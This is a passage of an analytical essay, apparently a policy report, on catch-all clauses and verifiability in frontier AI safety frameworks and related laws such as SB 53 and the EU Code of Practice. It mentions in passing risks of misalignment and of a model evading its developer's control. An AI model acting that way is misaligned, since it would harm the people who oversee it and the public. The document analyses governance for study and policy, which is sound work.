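# Catch-all clauses and verifiability in AI safety frameworks

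## What safety frameworks promise and how they are graded

An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer explains how it will keep severe risks from its most capable AI models at an acceptable level. These risks typically include a biological attack prepared with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the organisation that first proposed such frameworks.

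Developers adopted these policies voluntarily, but according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, so whether a company kept its word is now partly a legal question in California. But Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, observed that there was no universal standard for an acceptable level of risk and that each developer set its own.

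### Four parts and a trigger

Alaga and colleagues find four parts in a typical framework. In risk identification, the developer works out how a model could lead to catastrophe (a "threat model") and which capabilities would make that possible. In risk assessment, the developer runs evaluations designed to reveal those capabilities and sets the results that count as a warning. In risk mitigation, the developer matches safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's files, to each level of capability and sets red lines past which it stops. Risk governance covers people and procedure, such as who oversees the policy and who monitors compliance with it.

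If-then commitments connect the parts. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer that promises stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "if" half is a specific trigger, which is a stated condition, such as a capability threshold or a test score, that sets off a stated response.

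A trigger of this kind was met in August 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them with no human involved. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model even during development. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

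*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it monitored every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the threshold. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

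### How a risk goes unlisted

That sequence depended on someone having already written cybersecurity into the framework. OpenAI sets thresholds and required safeguards for a capability only if its risk meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to existing tools, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Because the risk must be measurable, a danger that nobody has built a good test for stays off the main list, however severe it might be. OpenAI keeps a second list, called "Research Categories", for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't meet the criteria. For these, it mostly promises further study, plus some fairly loosely worded potential responses.

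Some risks are on neither list. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) moved persuasion out of the Preparedness Framework and into the company's other policies. If a later model could shift the views of millions of voters, that ability would cross no threshold in the Preparedness Framework and trigger no safeguards under it. This is an unlisted risk, meaning a serious risk that the framework's named categories and thresholds do not cover. The example applies only to the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published to meet legal requirements, covers harmful manipulation.

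The risks that frameworks leave out vary by company and by year. In the METR survey, Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), while Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, and Williams and Freund note that it gave no explanation. Dangers may also arise that nobody has imagined, and even a carefully written list cannot cover those in advance. OpenAI seems to accept that its own list-based document is too narrow, since in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) it called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

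### Catch-all clauses

One remedy is a catch-all clause, a general provision to act on serious risk whether or not the framework names it. If the clause binds the developer, it creates a general fallback duty. Four elements define any such clause: what triggers it, who decides that it has been triggered, what must follow, and what record remains.

A bare catch-all clause might promise to "act whenever risk appears unacceptable". This depends on a judgement but leaves open who makes it, and "act" could mean halting a training run or holding a meeting. Perhaps the worst problem is that the clause requires no record. If managers looked at an alarming test result and decided that the risk was tolerable, they would not have to write that down, and an outsider could not tell whether anyone had looked at the result.

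A drafter can tighten three of these elements by naming an officer, listing the minimum steps that must follow, and requiring a dated written decision. The trigger is harder to tighten, because a catch-all clause with a closed list of conditions would no longer catch everything.

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards. A rule fixes in advance what is required, as a speed limit does. A standard states an aim and leaves its application to later judgement, as does a duty to drive at a reasonable speed for the conditions. Alaga and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two ways of regulating AI developers. Under a rules-based approach, the state may require a specific framework, whereas under a goals-based approach, it may require developers to keep risk acceptable and let them choose the method. Catch-all clauses are standards. Specific triggers are closer to rules, though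 often less so than they seem. OpenAI's Critical threshold, for example, depends on flaws in "many" hardened systems, without giving a number, and the required response is safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so both the trigger and the response leave a good deal to judgement.

### What verifying a commitment involves

Verifiability is how far an outsider with suitable access can establish whether a developer kept a commitment. It depends on whether two readers agree on what the commitment requires, whether an outsider can get the facts, and whether that outsider can then reach a conclusion from them.

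Alaga and colleagues warn that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the developer has promised. A catch-all clause is clearly open to this problem. One reader might think a risk "appears unacceptable" when the chance of disaster reaches ten per cent, while another might set the threshold at one in a million, and the clause gives no basis for choosing between them.

Outsiders cannot check any commitment, however exact, without access to the facts. Even if they know which test score crosses a threshold, they cannot tell whether it has been crossed unless the company shares the score. Bengio and colleagues report that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite partly addressed this with regular Risk Reports, which set out the company's view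 of overall risk and its reasons for going ahead. A third party also reviews each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Even when a commitment's wording is clear and the facts are public, there may be no one in a position to conclude whether the developer kept it. Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In the case of Astra, an outsider can tell from OpenAI's two announcements that the company declared the threshold met and delayed some work, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards then minimised the risk "sufficiently". So when a commitment has a specific trigger, it may be easy to check whether the duty arose but hard to check whether the developer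 fulfilled it. With a bare catch-all clause, both are hard to check, because the developer also decides whether the duty arose.

### The 2024 grading rubric

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a rubric so that governments, researchers and civil society could grade safety frameworks, instead of leaving companies to grade their own. The rubric has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators.

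| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Commitment difficulty; developer competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
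| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; implementation audits |

Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, that any further improvement would be marginal, and that the effort clearly matches the stakes. An F means complete failure. The graders might be experts answering a survey, a panel that grades, discusses and grades again (a Delphi study), or auditors with access to confidential material. In their paper, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung grade only invented frameworks, as examples. They concede that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, so different graders may well give different marks.

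The seven criteria carry no weights. Alaga and colleagues say that the criteria are unlikely to matter equally, and they advise against a single overall grade. In a footnote they do float a formula for one, in which each category score takes a weight and the three results are then multiplied:

(*w*₁ × Effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × Adherence) × (*w*₃ × Assurance)

As written, the weights don't affect any ranking, because together they multiply every framework's total by the same constant, *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃. (They would matter as exponents.) Multiplying the scores instead of adding them, however, can change the ranking. Suppose two frameworks have equal adherence, but one scores 9 out of 10 on effectiveness and 1 on assurance, while the other scores 5 on each. Adding these two scores gives 10 for both frameworks, while multiplying them gives 9 for the first and 25 for the second. A developer that gave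 up verifiability to gain robustness would lose nothing under addition and a great deal under multiplication, so choosing a formula means deciding how far one quality can make up for the other. Later graders did use weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

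### Where a catch-all clause would count

Alaga and colleagues define robustness as the extent to which a framework accounts for changes in the risks and for failures in the developer's own tests and safeguards. They explicitly have unlisted risks in mind, since they justify the criterion by citing the "unknown unknowns" that companies may fail to foresee. A robust framework still works if the developer missed a risk, misjudged a capability or relied on a safeguard that was weaker than expected. Graders assess robustness using four indicators.

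- Safety margins: the developer puts safeguards in place before they are necessary, or makes them stronger than necessary.
- Redundancies: the developer uses several complementary methods to assess and reduce risk, so that one can fail without disaster.
- Stress testing: the developer tries to anticipate how the framework could fail, checks it against a list of worst cases, or hires outsiders to attack its assumptions.
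- Revisions: the developer keeps reviewing the framework and updates it as knowledge improves, ideally stating the conditions under which the current version is valid.

None of the four indicators names a catch-all clause, and together they only partly cover what one would. A safety margin helps only where there is a threshold. Redundant tests and worst-case exercises may well find a danger that nobody had listed, which the developer can then add in a revision. But revisions take time, and the indicators don't specify what the developer must do between noticing the danger and amending the document, which is when a catch-all clause applies. A sympathetic grader could credit such a clause as a form of redundancy, but the rubric also allows a stricter grader to ignore it.

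Revisions also affect verification. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. That looks good under the revisions indicator, but anyone checking a decision from spring 2026 must first establish which version applied on the day. Revisions can also remove promises. The February version dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

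The rubric has no separate criterion for verifiability. The closest are the two assurance criteria, transparency and external scrutiny, which together have five indicators.

- Clarity: the language is understandable, precise, concise and consistent, and free of ambiguous terms.
- Comprehensiveness: the developer leaves out no key element, such as the pass mark for a test, and gives enough detail for a third party to implement the framework independently.
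- Rationales: the developer explains its main choices, for instance why it thinks certain safeguards adequate for a given capability.
- Expert review: independent experts examine whether the framework would work, both at the drafting stage and at each update.
- Implementation audits: third parties check, perhaps once a year, whether the company has done what it said it would do.

A catch-all clause needs at least one open term to work, but graders are told to reward precise terms. A developer that adds the sentence about unacceptable risk might therefore gain under robustness and lose under transparency. Alaga and colleagues warn that "robustness comes at a cost", and they tell graders to consider whether a measure's cost outweighs the reduction in risk. They do not say whether lost clarity counts as a cost. That loss may be unavoidable however the clause is drafted, in which case a developer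 must give up some verifiability for each gain in robustness. Or it may come from clauses that leave the decision-maker, the response and the record as vague as the trigger, in which case one framework could earn high marks for both.

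## General fallback clauses in current frameworks and AI laws

Few AI developers have promised to stop for any serious risk, listed or not. More often they have kept the freedom to stop, or said that they would think hard about stopping. The verb they choose determines what would count as a breach. A developer that writes "we will" takes on a duty and breaches it by doing anything else. If it writes "we may" or "we remain free to", it only gives itself permission, which it cannot breach. "We would strongly consider" expresses an intention, which a developer departs from only by failing to consider the matter, and outsiders rarely see what a company considers.

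### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic used to have something close to a binding general duty. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment was not limited to particular kinds of harm, so on its face it covered unlisted risks. In practice the duty was narrower, because the policy tied required safeguards to a list of capability thresholds. Anthropic could have released a model that was dangerous in some other way without crossing any threshold, and critics could have cited only the summary sentence quoted above.

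The pledge also had an escape clause. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close. By version 2.2, a broader exception in a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it used the exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

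Version 3.0 removed the pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It said it dropped the pledge because, if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace.

Anthropic replaced it with a set of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The two commitments that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

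- If Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying as needed.

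A third commitment applies when a competitor has a single better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match that safeguard, but not necessarily a delay.

Version 2.2 required the safeguards by default. A competitor's recklessness could excuse Anthropic from them, but doubt about competitors could not. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so when it is in doubt, it has no duty to delay. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

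The two scenarios also leave a large gap between them. If two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them has weak safeguards, Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful, so neither commitment to delay applies. This is roughly the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for when it rewrote the policy.

After readers said that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could be clearer about pausing, the company added a clarification in version 3.1 on 2 April 2026. Anthropic has worded this clarification in three ways. On its website, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it "remain[s] free to take measures such as pausing" in any circumstances it deems appropriate, and that this was already true under version 3.0. In the policy's changelog, it wrote that it "may consider pausing". In the policy itself, as of version 3.4, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to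 improve the safety of its models even in cases that the scenarios do not cover.

The website wording adds only reassurance, since any company is free to pause its own work. The policy wording goes a little further because it at least implies that somebody will weigh the question, but it sets no trigger, no minimum response and no duty to write anything down. Under the policy's general procedures, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) make the final decisions on development and deployment. The officer also interprets the policy where judgement is needed.

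Anthropic wrote in the April text that its listed commitments "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action". This general wording is well drafted because it can only add precautions, so Anthropic could not cite it to justify skipping a delay that one of the scenarios requires. This makes it a one-way clause, unlike the old escape clause, which existed to excuse Anthropic from specific safeguards.

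### The clauses in November 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic had determined that it met its threshold for automated AI research, which is part of the trigger for a mandatory delay. It treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

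A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety documentation that accompanies a model), Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But the commitments on competitors apply to a highly capable model that exists or is imminent, and a company-wide forecast doesn't establish whether there is one. Even if there is, Anthropic must also judge whether it has clear evidence about every competitor. An outsider who knew that the threshold had been met would therefore still not know whether the commitments required Anthropic to delay.

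Three weeks later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral".

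The pause is some evidence that a developer may act on serious risk without a binding clause, since the April text allowed a pause like this one but did not require it. Because the pause was optional, the text also sets no condition that Anthropic has to meet before it resumes. If Anthropic resumes too early, it will not have broken any commitment in that passage.

Amodei also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that, if the company ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This plain promise covers every kind of danger and names a drastic response, but it is a parenthesis in an essay and depends entirely on what the company believes. When Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current policy.

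### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's general provisions are spread across two frameworks. The main duties in the Preparedness Framework apply to three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a capability fails any of the five criteria for tracking but OpenAI determines that it presents "a real risk of severe harm", the company "may decide to monitor" it. OpenAI could therefore comply with the framework without tracking or monitoring a capability it knew to be dangerous.

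The nearest thing to a catch-all clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a short paragraph in an appendix. If a risk of severe harm "rapidly develops", OpenAI can ask its Safety Advisory Group to process the report urgently. The group's chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction as needed". The paragraph is not limited to the tracked categories, which makes it useful as a fallback. But it provides for no more than an urgent review and a conversation, and the words "as needed" leave any reaction to the chair and leadership.

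OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. Leadership can also decide without the group, so a slow review cannot prevent an emergency decision to halt or to continue. The board is likewise permitted, but not required, to reverse a decision "where necessary".

The conditions for loosening safeguards are stricter. Like Anthropic's old escape clause, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information to support that claim. By contrast,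 OpenAI does not have to announce anything when it learns of an unlisted danger and decides to do nothing.

These provisions may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the existing version to Astra on 1 September.

The firmer clause is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents its justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Documenting these conditions is good practice because it makes a developer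 easier to challenge if the conditions occur.

Still, the clause is narrower than it first appears. OpenAI currently applies the document to four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It has set no risk tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory", so it is unclear what exceeding an acceptable level would mean in that category. The duty concerns deployment, and the document covers internal use only in some cases. OpenAI publishes assessment results in system cards and other reports, but it commits to documenting the justification, not to publishing it in full.

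The two frameworks also set different thresholds for severity. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The risk of an AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet the threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, but not in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

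### Other developers, and the clauses compared

Microsoft's framework of February 2025 contained probably the broadest binding clause from a large developer. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if, while applying the framework, it identified a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate, and to stay paused until its mitigations were sufficient. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one covers development. It is less clear whether the clause covers unlisted risks, since a company applying a framework mostly finds the risks listed in it. In August 2025, xAI listed a temporary full shutdown of a system among the steps it might take if keeping the system running would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

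Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta had no comparable clause in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind and Amazon tied their main duties to listed capability thresholds, and Meta tied its duties to listed catastrophic outcomes.

| Clause | Trigger | Who decides | Required action | Published record | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy v3.4, general text on pausing | Any case outside the listed scenarios | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None | None specified | Intention and permission |
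| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, new categories | A capability presents a real risk of severe harm | OpenAI leadership, with advice | None, unless all five criteria are met | None specified | Permission |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, fast track | A risk of severe harm develops rapidly | Advisory group and leadership | Reaction "as needed" | None specified | Permission |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | OpenAI leadership, with advice | No deployment without further safeguards | Assessment results; justification documented | Binding duty, four categories |
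| Microsoft, 2025 framework | A risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Not named in the clause | Pause development and deployment | None in the clause | Binding duty |
| xAI, 2025 framework | Continued operation would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of catastrophe | xAI | None; shutdown is an option | None in the clause | Permission |

In every row, the developer decides whether the trigger has been met. That decision has different consequences under the binding duties than under the rest, and only one of the binding duties comes with a written justification.

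### What American state laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The law lets each developer decide the content of its thresholds and mitigations. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

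A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The penalty alone seems unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though a public finding that a company broke its safety commitments might.

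SB 53 does not require a catch-all clause, and its definition of catastrophic risk is a closed list. The definition covers only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A campaign of mass political persuasion would generally fall outside this definition, however much it damaged a country's institutions. A developer could therefore satisfy SB 53 with a framework that ignores every danger the definition leaves out.

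A second provision of the law may matter more for general promises. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition also covers statements outside the official framework. If a company announced that it would pause for any unacceptable catastrophic risk when its managers had already agreed never to do so, the Attorney General could perhaps bring a case based on that statement. Proving the case would require evidence of what the managers had agreed, probably from a whistleblower or internal documents.

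New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow the text of California's SB 53 closely. From January 2027, large developers there will also have to publish a framework and comply with it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also followed California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it.

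### The European Union's wider duty

European rules go further on unlisted risks. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to always assess four named risks, the same four that OpenAI now covers in its legal document. They must also run a process to identify other systemic risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then compare each risk with acceptance criteria they set themselves, and may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

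This is a binding general duty that also requires signatories to search for risks. A developer that has only promised to act on unacceptable risk can stay compliant by not looking for it. Under this duty, a signatory that didn't search would be in breach, and an inspector could establish that from its files without having to decide how dangerous the model was.

It is more difficult to judge how hard a company has looked for other risks. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and governments. That process has so far produced a public list of exactly the four categories that the Code names. An outsider reading the published framework cannot tell whether no fifth risk deserved a place or the search stopped early.

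Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can use the Code to show that they have done so. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. So several companies whose own frameworks lacked a general clause in 2025 had accepted one in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

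### Does punishing broken promises reward vague ones?

A law like SB 53 discourages precise commitments because the state punishes developers for departing from frameworks they write themselves. A company that promises to run a certain test every three months risks a penalty whenever it is late, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" risks very little. A well-advised company would therefore write less precise frameworks after such a law than before it, or move its precise and ambitious promises into a document that the law does not cover.

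Anthropic seems to have done the second. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its framework under the law and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Anthropic says the voluntary policy is not meant to be comprehensive, because it wants to keep the policy focused on the central measures against catastrophic risk "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". It uses "catastrophic risk" in the policy in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

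This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The statutory definition is narrow, and a single document written to satisfy California, New York and EU law would probably read like a contract. But the separation leaves the commitments about competitors and the general text on pausing in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic failed to delay a model when one of its scenarios required a delay, California would have to find a matching promise in the compliance framework or rely on the ban on misleading statements.

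The timing fits the argument less well. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, about two months after it had created a separate document for SB 53. If the penalty for non-compliance already did not apply to the voluntary policy, removing a pledge from that policy gave the company little protection, unless its lawyers feared that a court would read the two documents together. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, seems a better explanation than the fine.

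Anthropic also began loosening its wording long before any such law was in force. In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, it reported several small failures to follow the policy to the letter. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the evaluations had not been designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk, and one of the two lessons it drew was that it "needed to incorporate more flexibility".

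The new version extended the interval to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with a more general requirement. Anthropic had defensible reasons, including that the short interval had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer with confidence. Still, the company had made commitments specific enough to break, reported that it had broken them, and then made them less specific. Critics of SB 53 would predict a similar sequence, with a fine instead of embarrassment. A legal penalty would presumably strengthen the tendency to make commitments less specific, but that tendency existed without one.

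OpenAI's documents show the opposite pattern on one important matter. Its legal framework firmly rules out deploying a model with unacceptable risk, while its voluntary one has the looser "may decide to monitor". The most likely reason is that the EU Code requires signatories to decide whether risk is acceptable, so OpenAI could not leave the subject out. When a law prescribes the topic, a drafter can still choose loose wording, and OpenAI has done so in places. OpenAI still interprets which risk levels are acceptable, which safeguards are sufficient and which safety margins are appropriate, and it "may solicit" outside expertise but does not have to.

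The boundary between the two kinds of document is also less clear at OpenAI. In announcing the legal framework, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. A prosecutor could argue that this reference obliges OpenAI to comply with the appendix, and OpenAI could answer that referring to the appendix does not adopt it.

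So the incentive is probably real but weaker than argued, and its strength depends on how much of the content a law prescribes. SB 53 prescribes topics and leaves the detail to the developer, who can therefore be quite vague. A state could limit this vagueness by requiring more detail, but that would fix in place tests and safeguards that may be out of date within months.

### Proposals to strengthen the laws

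Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers treat that choice as an open one. They list how detailed frameworks should be among the decisions that California still has to make, alongside which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort reports of incidents. In their account, SB 53 works by trust and verification. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because the companies hold most of the expertise, and it makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check their claims. (Some of the people involved have since moved to the industry: one of the writers now works at Anthropic and one of the advisers at OpenAI.)

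On this view, vague frameworks are a problem mainly because they produce poor evidence. The Carnegie paper calls on California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two measures would make existing promises easier to check. They would not by themselves oblige a developer to act on a danger outside its framework, although incident reports might reveal such a danger sooner.

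Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would go beyond disclosure. It would include risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, and limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could be the most useful of these measures for a catch-all clause, because they could see whether managers who had promised to "strongly consider" a pause ever discussed one.

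## The case for commitments that outsiders can check

Supporters of specific triggers generally accept that any list will miss some dangers. But they argue that a promise restrains a developer only if outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it, and that nobody can tell when a clause on unacceptable risk has been broken.

### Agreeing on a condition in advance

If-then commitments began as a policy that people could support despite disagreeing about AI risk. In 2023, some people wanted to halt AI development and others thought it too early to worry. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer would stop scaling up only if tests found dangerous capabilities before its protections were ready. People who feared the technology would expect the policy to take effect soon, and the others would expect it to require little beyond the tests. METR wanted developers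 to move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments", and a catch-all clause is more or less a broad caution-oriented principle.

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, sets out the idea in detail. Karnofsky had worked on it with METR and later joined Anthropic. His main example is a model that can coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has perhaps a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The model meets the condition, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 per cent. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A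 developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets this condition, because it would involve amateurs releasing real weapons. Karnofsky suggests that volunteers could instead attempt similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or that the developer could give the model an exam in biology and chemistry that is much easier than coaching an amateur. A model that fails the exam probably can't coach an amateur, but passing doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are required once tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

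Supporters also valued the clarity of such commitments. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a forum post from the early debate, noted that they help outsiders predict what developers will do. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, complained in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies were a concrete proposal.

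Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that the most important risks might be ones that nobody had thought of yet, but he pointed out that many different dangers call for the same safeguards. If a trigger for biological risk made a developer tighten security around its models, thieves would also find it harder to steal a model and misuse it in some way that nobody had listed. Specific triggers can therefore provide a little of the robustness that a catch-all clause is meant to provide. However, this protection begins only once a model has met a listed trigger, and better security doesn't prevent misuse by the developer's own paying customers, such as mass political persuasion.

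### What a court can verify

Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people write and enforce agreements, helps explain why a vague promise may bind nobody. A publisher and a novelist may both know that a manuscript is dull, but a court can't establish much beyond its length and the date it arrived. The dullness is observable, meaning that the parties can see it, but only facts like the length are also verifiable, meaning that the parties can prove them to an outsider with the power to enforce the contract.

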